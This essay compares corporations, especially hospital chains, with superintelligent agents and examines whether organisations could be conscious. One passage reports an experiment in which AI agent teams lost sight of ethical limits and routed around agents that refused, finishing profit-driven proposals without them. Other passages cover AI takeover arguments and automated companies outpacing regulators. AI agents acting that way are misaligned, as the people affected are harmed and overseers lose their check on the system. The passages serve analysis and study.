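Psychologists have compared groups with individuals for about a century. AI Impacts surveyed some of the experiments and found that groups mostly did better, though it describes the survey as incomplete. In 1932, Shaw gave reasoning puzzles and word problems to individuals and to groups of four. The groups solved many more, and their members were good at rejecting one another's wrong suggestions. Thorndike found in 1938 that groups were better at solving crosswords but not at making them. In 1952, Taylor and Faust found that groups beat individuals at problems like Twenty Questions, but groups of four did no better than pairs.

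Results like these may show only that a group gets more tries than one person, not that people think better together. Suppose each person has a 20 per cent chance of solving a puzzle, and everyone recognises the right answer on hearing it. If four people work separately, the chance that at least one of them solves it is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 per cent. A group of four that solved 59 per cent of such puzzles would therefore have gained nothing from thinking together.

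How well members work together seems to matter. In 2010, Woolley and colleagues tested groups on several tasks, including visual puzzles, negotiation and draughts. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and their success was more closely related to how well members coordinated than to the members' average intelligence or that of the cleverest member. In 2015, McHaney and colleagues found that groups with a history of working together were better at detecting lies than newly formed groups. A hospital chain might therefore gain more from keeping a good team together than from hiring a brilliant executive. But these were small groups, and many of their tasks had answers that anyone could check, which is rarely true of a chain's strategy.

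A recent experiment used larger tasks and gave members different jobs, although the members were AI systems. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave twelve tasks to single AI agents and to teams of agents built from the same model. Ten of the tasks were to write business proposals, such as a plan to make a regional bank more profitable. The other two were to write software, including a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, while keeping costs low.

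On average, the teams met the business goals better than the single agents did. Part of the difference came from refusals rather than ability, because the single agents refused more often to write the proposal and scored badly when they refused. The experiment also can't show how much people would gain from the same division of labour.

### Predictable mistakes and missed opportunities

We would expect a superintelligence to make no mistakes that people could reliably predict. Yudkowsky thinks the share prices of large companies come close to this standard, since hardly anyone can reliably predict which way they will move. He thinks the companies themselves do not come close. For example, a company's forecasts may be too optimistic year after year, and its staff may know it.

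Averaging many people's opinions removes errors only to the extent that the errors differ. Suppose 100 managers in a hospital chain forecast next year's births, and each forecast has a standard error of 100 births. If their errors are independent, the average forecast has a standard error of only 10. If they all rely partly on the same out-of-date census, and any two of their errors have a correlation of 0.25, the standard error of the average is about 51, and asking more managers would not bring it below 50.

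A superintelligence should also choose strategies that people cannot improve on. Modern chess programs already meet this standard against ordinary players. An amateur who thinks such a program has made a bad move should assume she has missed something. A comment on AI Impacts' survey argues that nobody should trust a company in this way. A company's share price often jumps when it fires its chief executive or abandons a policy that outsiders had known for years was a mistake.

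Hospital chains do poorly on this test too. If a nurse thinks her hospital is wasting money by spending more on temporary staff than it would cost to keep the permanent staff who are leaving, she may be right. The chain could have a reason she doesn't know about, such as a plan to close her ward, but she needn't assume it does.

### Speed, self-improvement and conflict

Adding people doesn't make any of them think faster. Suppose one person would need 100 weeks to plan a new ward, and 10 of those weeks go to steps that must be done one after another. If the rest of the work divides perfectly, ten people could finish in 19 weeks and ninety people in 11, but no number of people could finish in less than 10.

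Organisations are often slower than their members. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of somebody stealing chewing gum from a shop owned by the American retailer Target. An employee can react at once, but only at human speed, and any extra intelligence comes from procedures the company worked out months or years before. A hospital's emergency team can reach a patient whose heart has stopped within minutes because the hospital planned for it, but a committee might take months to change that plan.

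Some AI researchers expect that a system able to improve its own design would get better at improving itself, which could make its abilities grow very quickly. Yudkowsky sees little sign of this in corporations. Few even use internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a new hospital will open on time. He suggests this is because the results might embarrass overconfident managers. More fundamentally, most of a company's thinking happens in human brains, which the company can't redesign. A hospital chain can train its staff and buy them better software, but the gains rarely make the next improvement much easier.

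The people in a corporation also have conflicting goals. An executive may turn down a profitable plan because she could go to prison for it, or because it would mean too much work. Doctors, administrators and trustees may want different things from the same hospital, and majorities of them can prefer plan A to plan B, B to C, and C to A. For these reasons, Yudkowsky thinks we shouldn't expect a corporation to pursue any single goal consistently.

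### Powerful agents with imperfect aims

Many people who worry about AI fear that a very capable system will pursue a goal that only roughly matches what its makers intended. Companies seem to show what happens then. Tobacco companies kept selling cigarettes long after they had good evidence that smoking killed people. The long-term care hospitals that timed discharges by Medicare's payment formula are a milder example.

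Kuipers thought competition makes the problem worse. Corporations that fail to gather and protect wealth tend to disappear, so the survivors are mostly good at it. They can use their wealth to influence voters and laws, including the laws that are supposed to control them. Hospital chains have a reason to do this, since governments set many of their prices.

Companies are good evidence that a powerful agent with imperfect aims will cause some harm, but they don't show that the harm must be extreme. A hospital chain's aims overlap with other people's, because it can't earn money for long unless patients come and somebody pays for their care. Kuipers himself denied that companies have to behave like psychopaths. American law lets a company's directors consider employees and the community, as long as they can justify this by the shareholders' long-term interests. Outsiders can also correct some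 of the harm, as Medicare could by changing its formula for long-term care hospitals.

### Grace's argument from the record of companies

The researcher Katja Grace uses the record of companies to question a common argument that AI could cause human extinction or some other permanent catastrophe. Her version of the argument, in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, has roughly these steps:

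1. People will probably build AI systems that are more capable than any person and that pursue goals.
2. The goals of these systems will probably be very bad for people, because it is hard to specify a good goal and hard to give it to a system.
3. If most of these systems have bad goals, they will probably take control of the future, and it will go very badly.

Grace then replaces the AI systems in the argument with corporations, which also pursue goals that don't quite match humanity's and can do far more than any individual. By the same reasoning, we should expect corporations to destroy humanity or take control of its future. They do cause real problems, but few people expect them to end the world. Grace concludes that the argument "proves too much", because it also leads to a conclusion we have good reason to reject.

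Grace says corporations may differ from AI in relevant ways. They consist of people, who can rein them in somewhat, and they may not be smart or coherent enough to do so much damage. But she says anyone making the argument about AI then has to mention these differences and show that they matter. She still considers an AI catastrophe a reasonable concern, though she doesn't see how anyone could conclude that it is overwhelmingly likely.

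The point about people is persuasive for a hospital chain. Its directors might approve a plan that harms strangers, but they would hardly approve one that would kill the directors themselves and their children. Even a much less extreme plan needs many people's help. If a chain decided to withhold pain relief from patients who couldn't pay, nurses would have to carry out the decision, and some would refuse, resign or call a newspaper.

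Other organisations also limit what a chain can do. Its rivals, lenders and insurers have intelligent staff of their own, and a court can punish executives personally even if their crime made money for the chain. HCA's 320,000 employees are about a thousandth of the American population, too few to overpower everyone else even if they all wanted to.

These replies explain why companies haven't destroyed the world, but they also imply that Grace is partly right that power and imperfect goals aren't enough to make an agent extremely dangerous. Anyone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous has to argue that it could escape the limits on companies, for instance by becoming more capable than all human organisations combined.

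Companies may also be too mild a comparison, because the largest governments are much more powerful. Some governments have killed millions of people, and several have nuclear weapons that could kill many more. So the record of large organisations in general is less reassuring than that of companies, even though no organisation has yet come close to ruling everyone.

### Organisations staffed by AI systems

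Companies have many limits because they are made of people, and future companies might not be. Genewein and colleagues discuss fully automated corporations, in which AI systems do the work of employees and managers. They draw on List and Pettit's theory to suggest that such a company could be a group agent in its own right.

An automated company could do better in almost every area where Yudkowsky finds corporations weak. Its members could think faster as computers improved. The company could copy a worker, along with everything the worker had learned, as many times as it needed. Copies that all had the same goal would have less to fight about. In a human organisation, information usually passes through layers of management because nobody can listen to thousands of people. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive might, in a fairly literal sense, be able to talk to every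 employee. The company could also improve its workers' basic design, which a human organisation cannot do.

A hospital chain would be harder to automate than an accounting firm, because people have to set bones and deliver babies. But in the invented maternity case, the planning rule, the forecast and the budget were all office work. If AI systems had done that work, there would have been no finance clerk to complain to a journalist about the closure, although the midwives still could have.

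The experiment with AI teams suggests another way this internal check could fail. For the business proposals, Shen and colleagues measured ethical behaviour by how closely the results followed the principles that the AI company Anthropic publishes for its own models. With one of these models, single agents scored 2.27 points higher than teams on a seven-point scale, even excluding cases where an agent refused the task. Agents in teams often worked on a narrow part of the problem and lost sight of the wider ethical limits. When some agents refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and finished the proposal without them.

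Managers can also work around a nurse who objects, so this behaviour isn't unique to machines. The researchers chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflicted, and they didn't test teams of people, so we can't conclude from the results whether an automated hospital chain would behave worse than an ordinary one. The models date from 2025, and developers might train later ones to notice when a colleague has objected. Well-trained AI staff could be more willing than people to refuse a harmful order, since they wouldn't depend on a wage.

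If every AI copy in a team has the same blind spot, asking more copies won't reveal it, just as asking more managers doesn't correct an error they all share. Genewein and colleagues treat it as an open question how much nearly identical AI systems gain from working together.

Outside checks on a hospital chain would depend on who else used AI. If regulators, rivals and insurers automated too, a chain that thought a hundred times faster might be no harder to control than one is now. The danger would be greater if the chain automated and its regulator didn't. A six-month review can stop a board that meets four times a year, but it would be much less useful against a chain that could revise its plans every hour.

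Today's hospital chains resemble a superintelligence only partly. They are far more capable than any person at work that people can divide among themselves, but they may be no wiser than their best executives about what to do with that capability. The comparison concerns only what a system can do and which goals it pursues, so it does not show whether a chain feels anything. Kuipers could therefore call corporations intelligent agents and add, without contradiction, that they were unlikely to be conscious.

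## Whether there is anything it is like to be an organisation

In 1978 the philosopher Ned Block imagined the people of China acting out the workings of a human brain. Each person has a two-way radio and acts roughly like a nerve cell, sending a signal whenever the right signals come in. Together they operate an artificial body that behaves as a person would. If having a mind is only a matter of functional states, this system has a mind and should feel pain when someone treads on the body's foot. Block thought it absurd to suppose that the nation would feel anything beyond what its citizens feel.

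Many people find it hard to imagine an organisation being conscious, though surveys suggest that this reaction may vary between cultures. The reaction isn't much of an argument by itself. List quotes Bryce Huebner's reply that it is just as hard to imagine a mass of neurons, blood and bones being conscious, and we know that some such masses are.

The case for experience is weaker for a hospital chain than for Block's nation, because nobody has arranged the chain's staff to copy a brain. Someone who accepts that the nation would feel pain still needs a reason to think that the chain feels anything when it closes a maternity unit.

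### From rabbits to the United States

A reason that doesn't depend on copying a brain comes from Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*. He addresses materialists, who think that we have experiences because the matter we consist of has the right organisation. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Rabbits have experiences.
2. Aliens who behaved much as we do would have experiences too, even if their bodies worked quite differently.
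3. A conscious being need not be all in one piece.
4. A conscious being can have smaller animals as its working parts.
5. If clever beings of these scattered or composite kinds can have experiences, so can ones no brighter than a rabbit.
6. The United States has the features that materialists use to explain why brains are conscious, and has them at least as fully as a rabbit does.
7. So if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious.

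Two invented species support the premises about scattered and composite beings. One is the supersquid, an ocean animal whose brain is spread over a thousand detachable tentacles that communicate by light. A supersquid can send its tentacles off to hunt without interrupting its train of thought, because the signals still arrive almost at once. Supersquids write about their dreams and argue about the nature of consciousness, so it would be odd to deny that they have experiences merely because water separates their parts.

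Schwitzgebel imagines "antheads", aliens from a planet around Antares that look like woolly mammoths. They settle on Earth, take jobs, run for office and enjoy Shakespeare, though they think about ten times more slowly than we do. Their heads and humps contain ten million insects instead of neurons, and no single insect knows who Shakespeare was. Schwitzgebel thinks a materialist who worked with an anthead every day would have no good reason to call it an automaton.

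He begins with how much information people in the United States exchange. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons with about 1,000 connections each, or 100 trillion connections. The country has about 300 million people, and each eye has about 100 million light-sensitive cells. Much of what people look at is the work of other people. If only 1/300 of this visual stimulation counts as an exchange between people, there are also about 100 trillion connections between people in the country.

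The same arithmetic gives HCA's 320,000 employees about 107 billion connections, a thousandth of the figure for a human brain. But a mouse has fewer than 100 million neurons, so if each has as many connections as a human neuron, the mouse has fewer than 100 billion connections, roughly the same as the hospital chain. We shouldn't make much of this comparison, because the calculation counts even an employee's glance at a corridor wall. Schwitzgebel agrees that a huge computer download would not be conscious however much information it moved. For a system to be conscious, the information also has to guide flexible action towards goals, and the system probably has to monitor itself.

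A hospital chain opens clinics where the population is growing, audits its own wards and describes itself to investors, and its records connect it to a long history of dealing with patients and rivals. It is unclear whether it does these things as flexibly as a rabbit escapes a fox. Schwitzgebel chose a whole country as his example because he thought it was the most plausible case of a conscious group. When he asks whether the oil company Exxon-Mobil would be conscious too, he answers, "I don't know".

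He argues that materialists cannot easily deny that the United States is conscious. They could say that nobody is conscious, or that consciousness requires language, but a language requirement would rule out dogs and babies and might still count a country that issues statements as conscious. They could say that consciousness requires neurons, but they would then have to explain what neurons do that nothing else in the universe could. He is not certain of his conclusion, and thinks he may only have shown that materialists need better criteria for consciousness, or that we should distrust any theory of mind meant to cover every possible being.

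Daniel Dennett objected to Schwitzgebel on more practical grounds that a country is so unlike a person that calling it conscious will mislead people. This is a sensible warning about hospitals too. Even if a hospital chain had experiences, its "anger" at a regulator couldn't involve a racing heart or tight jaw, and we would have no idea what filing a lawsuit felt like to it. But the warning is about how we describe the chain's experiences, and it leaves open whether the chain has any.

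### Conscious beings inside a conscious being

A materialist who grants that organisations have everything else required for consciousness might still exclude them because they contain people. According to Schwitzgebel's blog post *Kammerer's New Anti-Nesting Principle* (2015), materialists who deny that organisations are conscious must hold either that individuals have some structural feature that groups lack, or that consciousness cannot "nest", with one conscious being inside another.

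In the 1960s Hilary Putnam adopted a rule of the second kind, stipulating that no organism that can feel pain divides into parts that can each feel pain. The rule implies that no organisation with human members can feel pain. Putnam gave little reason for it beyond wanting to avoid treating a swarm of bees as a single organism that can feel pain.

Block found an awkward consequence of Putnam's rule. Suppose tiny conscious creatures enter your brain and each takes over the work of one neuron. You behave as before and insist you can still see and feel. Under the rule, you have stopped having experiences because you now have conscious parts.

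The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory leads to a similar restriction. The theory holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its parts depend on one another in ways that any division of it would destroy. Its "exclusion postulate" adds that when one such system lies within another, only the one with the most integrated information has experience. A person's brain presumably integrates far more information than the hospital she works for, so the theory implies that she is conscious and the hospital isn't.

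The postulate implies that people would lose consciousness if they belonged to a group that integrated more information than any of their brains did. Schwitzgebel imagines this happening to the voters in an enormous election with many linked ballot questions. A single postal vote could push the electorate past the threshold, and no voter would behave any differently afterwards. Tononi defends the postulate by Occam's razor, the advice not to assume more things than we need. But he also allows that a photodiode, a simple light sensor, may have a tiny amount of experience, so he needs a good reason to deny that groups have any.

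### Kammerer's narrower rule

The philosopher François Kammerer (2015), in *How a materialist can deny that the United States is probably conscious*, tries to keep the idea behind these rules without the strange results. Suppose that a whole has the kind of organisation that would normally make it conscious. On his principle, it still lacks the experience in question if two conditions hold:

- **A.** Some part of the whole does a job that requires it to have conscious thoughts about the whole.
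- **B.** If no part did a job of that kind, the whole would no longer have the organisation that seemed to make it conscious.

By this test, the antheads still count as conscious, because the insects inside them have no thoughts about the whole animal. The person with creatures in her brain also counts as conscious, since ordinary neurons could do what the creatures do. The United States does not, because it could not pass laws or fight wars if none of its citizens had any concept of the country.

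A hospital chain fails for the same reason. A porter can push a bed without thinking about the chain, but the finance staff have to think about what it owes and the directors about what it should become. Without such thoughts, there would be no budget and no closure plans. The principle does allow that if staff moved patients between twelve hospitals by purely local rules, and this somehow produced behaviour as rich as a rabbit's, the system might have experiences that its members knew nothing about.

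Kammerer argues that his principle is not arbitrary, because we shouldn't credit something with consciousness if other beings' mental states already explain what it does. A puppet may seem cross, but the puppeteer's intentions explain its movements.

Schwitzgebel (2016) replies in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* by asking whether citizens think about the entity he means. He means something like the residents together with their computers and messages, but a citizen who thinks of "the United States" may mean the government or the land. Hospitals raise the same difficulty. A nurse who thinks about HCA may picture the parent company with its shares and lawyers, but the best candidate for experience would be a network of staff, doctors and machines with no agreed name. If nobody thinks about that network, the principle does not rule out that it has experiences.

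His most inventive objection concerns Leo, who monitors video from the sea floor for a conscious group. On Monday, Leo has never heard of the group. On Tuesday, he learns of it and works as usual. On Wednesday, he is depressed and nearly stops work, but continues because he doesn't want the group to lose its view of the sea floor. His work now arguably depends on his thinking about the group, so on the view being criticised, the group stops seeing. By Thursday he has cheered up, and the group sees again. The same video passes through the group in the same way all week.

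A defender of Kammerer could say that the thought Leo had on Wednesday isn't truly required, since he managed without it on Monday. But a stricter standard for what counts as required also makes it harder to show that a finance director's conscious thoughts are required. An unconscious machine might do her job, and the principle allows for complex systems that do complex jobs without experience.

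They also disagree about which explanation is simpler. Schwitzgebel observes that if an army lands on one beach because it offers the clearest route to the capital, listing the motives of every general and private would take much longer. List makes a similar case for citing a chain's intentions. But this argument supports experience less than intentions. Saying that the chain wanted a larger margin may shorten an explanation, whereas adding that it felt anxious about the margin doesn't seem to help us predict anything more.

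### Theories that connect function with experience

Arguments about antheads can't settle whether an organisation is conscious without a theory of what makes anything conscious. List calls such a theory a "psycho-physical bridge principle", a statement of which functional or physical conditions go with experience. Some philosophers think the true principle holds necessarily, and others, following David Chalmers, think it is an extra law of nature. Either way, we need to know what it is before we can apply it to a hospital. List would trust a principle with unusual cases only if it got the ordinary ones right, counting people, chimpanzees and dogs as conscious but not tables or engines.

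If every agent has experiences, then every group agent does too. Thermostats might also count as agents, and so have experiences. Requiring a certain level of complexity would exclude them, but somebody has to choose that level, and choosing it with hospital chains in mind would not show whether hospital chains have experiences.

**Higher-order theories** hold that a mental state is conscious when the system also represents itself as being in that state. On this view, I see a red light consciously because something in me registers that I am seeing it. An organisation could do something similar. If the chain's audit office reports that the planners believe births are falling too fast, the chain represents one of its own beliefs. List sees no barrier to groups having this ability. But he has doubts about the theory, because many animals probably cannot represent their own mental states, and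 it seems wrong to deny that a dog feels pain.

**Global workspace theory**, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, compares the mind to a collection of specialists with one small shared stage. The specialists do most of their work separately and unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when it reaches the stage, where all of them can use it. Many hospitals hold a short meeting every morning that works quite like this stage. Departments report their free beds and urgent cases, and the meeting's conclusions go back to all of them and change what they do that day.

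If such a workspace is enough for experience, a well-run hospital may have some. But we have seen that organisations achieve access consciousness fairly easily, and the morning meeting may be just an example of it. Christian List worries that the theory accounts for access and that experience is only stipulated to come with it. Chalmers likewise objected that nothing in the theory explains why information in the workspace should feel like anything.

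**Biological theories** connect experience with living brains or with particular activity in them. All of them exclude hospital chains, except perhaps a version that would count Block's nation as conscious because it simulates a brain. In 1990 Francis Crick and Christof Koch linked consciousness to neurons firing in step, especially about 40 times a second. Neurons also fire in step during a generalised seizure, when people lose consciousness, so firing in step cannot be sufficient for consciousness. Andy Clark has suggested that experience needs coordination accurate to the millisecond, which no chain run by email could have. But Schwitzgebel asks why planet-sized aliens who acted and spoke as thoughtfully as we do should have no experiences just because signals took hours to cross their brains.

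**Integrated information theory** does not tie experience to any particular material. Unlike the workspace theory, it starts from physical interactions and does not refer to what a system can report. One argument for it is that the cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex but seems to contribute nothing to experience. The theory would lead us to expect this, because the cerebellum appears to be much less integrated. Other evidence comes from sending a magnetic pulse into people's brains. When people are awake, the cortex responds with a widespread and complicated pattern. When they lose consciousness, the response stays local or becomes uniform.

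### The tests published in 2025

Supporters of the workspace and integrated-information theories agreed in advance on experiments that could count against either theory. The Cogitate Consortium, a group of laboratories, ran the experiments and published the results in *Nature* in 2025. It recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects and letters for different lengths of time.

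Supporters of integrated information theory had expected areas towards the back of the brain to stay synchronised for as long as a person saw an image. The researchers found activity there that lasted as long as the image, but no lasting synchrony. Supporters of the workspace theory had expected a burst of activity in frontal areas when an image appeared and again when it disappeared. The second burst was mostly missing, and the frontal areas carried less information about what people saw than predicted.

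So both theories are weaker but not refuted. In 2023 more than a hundred researchers also signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience, a charge its defenders reject.

The experiments bear only indirectly on hospitals. They tested where and when certain signals should occur in human brains, and nobody measured the integrated information of a whole brain, which is far beyond present methods. If the results had clearly favoured the workspace theory, it would be more likely that a shared workspace matters for consciousness in people, but we would still have to decide whether one made of meetings and spreadsheets could serve the same purpose.

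### Calculating integrated information for two hospitals

List uses a simplified version of the theory's measure, Φ (phi), following the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who rejects the theory. This version applies to a system whose parts each have two possible states, with a rule that determines every part's next state from the parts' present states.

Split the system into two groups of parts, A and B. Suppose that we know A's present state but choose B's at random. How uncertain are we about A's next state? The answer, in bits, measures how strongly A depends on B:

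EI(B→A) = H(next state of A, given the present state of A)

H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. We calculate the dependence in both directions and add the results. We then divide the sum for each possible split by the number of parts in the smaller group. The split with the lowest result is the system's weakest point, and Φ is the sum for that split before the division.

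Suppose a hospital chain has two hospitals, East and West, with two departments each. Each department is either busy (1) or quiet (0), and at each step it copies the previous state of the other department in its hospital.

There is only one way to split East's two departments. If we know only the first department's current state, its next state is a coin toss, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The same is true of the second department, so East's Φ is 2 bits. West's is also 2 bits. For the chain, we can split East from West. Neither hospital's next state depends on the other, so the chain's Φ is 0.

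Suppose managers add one link, so that East's first department now responds to West's first department as well as to its own partner. It becomes busy if exactly one of those two was busy, and otherwise becomes quiet (a rule called XOR, or "exclusive or"). Everything else stays the same.

If we split East from West again, we lose 1 bit, because we can't predict East's first department without knowing about West. West doesn't depend on East, so the total stays at 1 bit. Dividing it by 2, the number of departments on each side, gives a score of 0.5. Every other split scores 2, so this is the chain's weakest point, and the chain's Φ is the 1 bit lost there. Each hospital's own Φ is still 2 bits if we hold the other hospital's state fixed. Since 1 is less than 2, the exclusion postulate implies that the hospitals have experience and the chain has none.

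Adding links can reverse the result. Suppose East's second department XORs its partner's state with that of West's second department, and West's first department XORs its partner's state with that of East's first. Splitting East from West now cuts off 2 bits of influence in one direction and 1 in the other, for a total of 3 bits. Dividing the total by two gives a score of 1.5. No other split scores lower, so the chain's Φ is the undivided total, 3 bits.

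| Links between the hospitals | Φ of each hospital | Φ of the chain | Where the postulate places experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 bits | 0 bits | In each hospital |
| One | 2 bits | 1 bit | In each hospital |
| Three | 2 bits | 3 bits | In the chain only |

This is a toy example. Real departments have far more than two states, nobody has a complete diagram of how they influence one another, and newer versions of the theory define Φ differently. It also leaves out the staff, whose brains would presumably have a far higher Φ than either the hospitals or the chain. But it shows that Φ depends on how the parts affect one another, and that adding parts doesn't raise it by itself. A chain could buy a hundred more hospitals and still have a Φ of 0 if each hospital ran independently of the others.

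It also shows why some people distrust the theory. According to the theory, four switches wired as in the last row of the table would have a little experience, though hardly anyone would worry about turning them off. Aaronson described a mathematical system that only performs a mechanical calculation yet has an enormous Φ. List replies that his argument against organisations requires a high Φ to be necessary for consciousness, not sufficient.

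### Why List expects organisations to score low

Nobody can calculate Φ for a real hospital chain, but List gives three reasons to expect it to be lower than even a mouse brain's.

Large organisations consist of units that mostly run themselves. In a hospital chain, the nurses, pharmacists and surgeons at one hospital affect one another all day, while a hospital two hundred miles away affects them mainly through head office. Separating the two hospitals would cut rather few connections.

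We might look instead for a part of the chain that resembles a cortex, such as its board. List thinks a board would go on working tolerably well if a random process replaced part of it. Suppose that one of nine directors votes by tossing a coin. Her vote decides the matter only when the other eight split evenly, which happens about 5 per cent of the time if each of them independently has an 80 per cent chance of supporting a proposal. By contrast, we could not replace a large part of a cortex with noise and expect the rest to carry on.

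His last reason is that individual people do most of the thinking in an organisation. When a hospital diagnoses a rare disease, one doctor may do most of the thinking and then pass the ward a single line in the notes. Schwitzgebel had heard a similar suggestion from Chalmers, and replied by imagining a mammoth steered by two little people in its hump. He agreed that one could plausibly deny that the mammoth as a whole is conscious, since its cleverness is really theirs. But he thought that a country, with its millions of members constantly exchanging information, was too different from the mammoth for the comparison to settle the question. He added that a rabbit may also spot a snake mainly with a specialised part of its brain, which then passes the information to the rest.

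The exclusion postulate would give List an independent argument against organisations having experience, since the staff's brains surely integrate more information than the organisation does. He doesn't rely on it, and concludes that a group agent has at most a very small amount of experience.

### Kramer's reply

Max Kramer, in *What it might be like to be a group agent*, accepts integrated information theory for the sake of argument but thinks List has described the wrong groups. A company's public relations office may work without regard to what its personnel office is doing, but a platoon in battle has to combine what its soldiers see and hear in order to keep track of the enemy.

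He answers the argument about random replacement with the example of tennis doubles partners. If one started moving at random, the other would have to cover the whole court and would play quite differently. He also doubts that a board would function as well as List supposes. In response to the claim that individuals do most of the thinking, he mentions couples who have lived together for years and divide up what they remember. One knows the birthdays and the other knows where the documents are, so together they can often recall something that neither could recall alone.

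An emergency team fits these examples well. When a patient's heart stops, one nurse presses on the chest, another gives drugs, a doctor watches the monitor, and each responds to what the others have just done. If one of them behaved at random, the attempt would fail. Kramer's reply may therefore support the case for the team much more than the case for the hospital chain that employs it. But he points out that companies also coordinate at times, since launching a product draws on information from nearly every office. Similarly, a hospital chain might resemble a platoon more when responding to an epidemic than on an ordinary day.

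In his reply, Kramer counts only the information relevant to the group's task, but the Φ that List uses covers every physical dependence between the parts, whether or not it matters to the group. Each tennis player's brain contains an immense number of connections, and comparatively little information passes between the two players, so separating them would leave most of the interactions intact. To defend a significant Φ for the pair, Kramer would have to show that, under the theory, we can ignore most of what goes on inside each head.

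Kramer also rejects the exclusion postulate. Tononi and Koch support it by saying that every experience is definite, containing what it contains and no more. Kramer grants this but points out that several people can each have a definite experience of the same scene, so a group might have its own definite experience alongside those of its members. His example is a group that has worked out the most common age among its members, though each of them knows only her own. This shows that a group can have information none of its members has, as the hospital with the dangerous pumps did, but not that the group experiences anything.

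Without the postulate, he has to explain how many experiences could combine into one. Philosophers call this the combination problem, and it also troubles panpsychists, who think that even the smallest bits of matter have some experience. Sam Coleman argues that combination is impossible. Suppose one person sees only red and another sees only blue. A larger being that saw both colours would have neither person's point of view, because each person's experience leaves the other colour out. Its point of view would be a third one, so the original two would not have combined.

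Kramer answers that a group may alter its members' experiences as it takes them up, while the experiences stay the same in the members. He draws on the philosopher Luke Roelofs, who holds that an experience can belong to more than one subject. This makes combination easier to describe, but it doesn't explain why communication between people should produce a new subject. When two nurses tell each other what they see, each learns something, and we can describe everything that happens afterwards without supposing that a third being has seen both things.

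If groups do have experiences, Kramer expects them to depend heavily on the group's task. A platoon might see and hear but would probably have no sense of touch, since the soldiers don't need to share what they are touching. A corporation would have no experiences when its employees were not at work. A hospital never closes, so it might have experiences for more of the day than most companies. If an emergency team had experiences, they would begin with the alarm and end within the hour, and the team's members would not notice them stop.

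### Pettit's milder consciousness

List's co-author Philip Pettit defended a form of group consciousness in *Consciousness Incorporated* (2018). According to Schwitzgebel's blog post *Flavors of Group Consciousness* (2019), Pettit wanted a form that would interest philosophers without being too "challenging and mysterious". Schwitzgebel found it "not entirely clear" how far Pettit was committed to groups having experiences of their own.

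Whether List could accept that organisations have a milder consciousness depends on what "consciousness" means here. If it means that a hospital chain can keep track of its own commitments and answer for them, he could accept it, since he already holds that groups can be aware of things without feeling anything.

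## Guilt, public intuitions and moral standing

Many people seem to share List's view that an organisation can be aware of something without feeling anything about it. In 2008 the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz published experiments in which they asked people how natural various sentences about a company sounded. People readily accepted sentences about what the company intended, but were much more reluctant to accept that it was "getting depressed" or "experiencing great joy", two of the examples that Scientific American gives.

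The ratings depended on wording. People gave an unexpectedly high score to a sentence about Acme "experiencing a sudden urge" to advertise on the internet, so Knobe and Prinz tried two versions of it on new participants. On a seven-point scale, the version with "experiencing" now averaged 2.9, and the version with "feeling" averaged 3.9. They suspected that the original high score was due to chance.

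They also described a chair that a sorceress had enchanted so that it could think, plan and complain. When asked whether the chair could feel happy or sad, people answered 5.6 out of 7 on average, compared with 1.8 for Acme. A chair looks nothing like a human body, so people can't have been judging by physical resemblance alone. But Sytsma and Machery point out that they may have been judging by behaviour. The enchanted chair complains when someone ignores its requests, much as a person would, and a company does nothing quite like that. Later studies with stricter designs also failed to reproduce the sharp difference between people's willingness to attribute intentions to a company and their willingness to attribute feelings to it.

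Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian compared Americans with people in Hong Kong. Both groups attributed feelings to individuals more readily than to organisations, but the gap was smaller in Hong Kong. List quotes their conclusion that the intuition against group experience is "to some extent, culturally specific". Björnsson and Hess, citing a study by Phelan and colleagues, mention that people who say a company is upset may have particular individuals in mind. If a newspaper reports that a hospital is grieving for a surgeon, for example, most readers probably picture her colleagues.

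Brain scans suggest that we think about groups' minds in much the same way as individuals' minds. In 2014 Adrianna Jenkins and colleagues found that the brain regions people use to think about another person's thoughts were also active when they thought about a group's. Adam Waytz and Liane Young had reported in 2012 that the more of a mind people attributed to a group, the less they attributed to its members. People also held a group more responsible for its actions when it seemed to have more of a mind. So a headline about what a hospital "wanted" could make readers think less about what its nurses and managers wanted.

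These experiments are weak evidence about organisations themselves. The scans show how readers think, and people also think about the minds of fictional characters when they read novels. The trade-off is a fact about attention or judgment, since List's account of group agents doesn't imply that a nurse has less of a mind when her hospital has more of one. People also never find out whether they were right about a company's joy, whereas a midwife can check her judgment of a patient's pain by asking the patient. The experiments are more useful for predicting how jurors, voters and patients will treat an organisation, for example when it apologises.

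### An apology for the pumps

Suppose the hospital with the dangerous painkiller pumps finally connects the deaths, the drug orders and the families' letters. An inquiry finds that the hospital never checked the new pumps and that at least one patient would have lived if it had. The hospital writes to that patient's daughter that it is "deeply sorry". The chief executive who signs the letter started last week, and the clerk who typed it has typed many others like it. This raises the question of whether any person, or the hospital itself, is sorry.

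Björnsson and Hess think the hospital could feel guilt in the sense that matters for holding it responsible. They list the features that go with guilt in a person and argue that a corporation can have a counterpart of each, and so a "moral equivalent" of guilt. LeBar (2019) stresses that, on their view, the collective itself must have the relevant capacities, so the medical director's own guilt isn't enough. The table applies their list to the hospital.

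| Feature of guilt | A nurse who gave a wrong dose | The hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one is to blame | She accepts that the overdose was her fault | The board adopts the inquiry's finding as the hospital's position |
| Attention to the wrong | She keeps going over what happened | The deaths stay on the agenda of every board meeting |
| Regret, and readiness to submit | She is sad and doesn't argue with the family | It publishes the inquiry's report and cooperates fully with inspectors |
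| Willingness to bear costs | She accepts a reprimand | It compensates the family without waiting for a lawsuit |
| Willingness to change | She checks every dose twice | It tests every new pump before use |
| A motive that isn't merely strategic | She would feel the same if nobody found out | It would tell the family even if they could never have found out |

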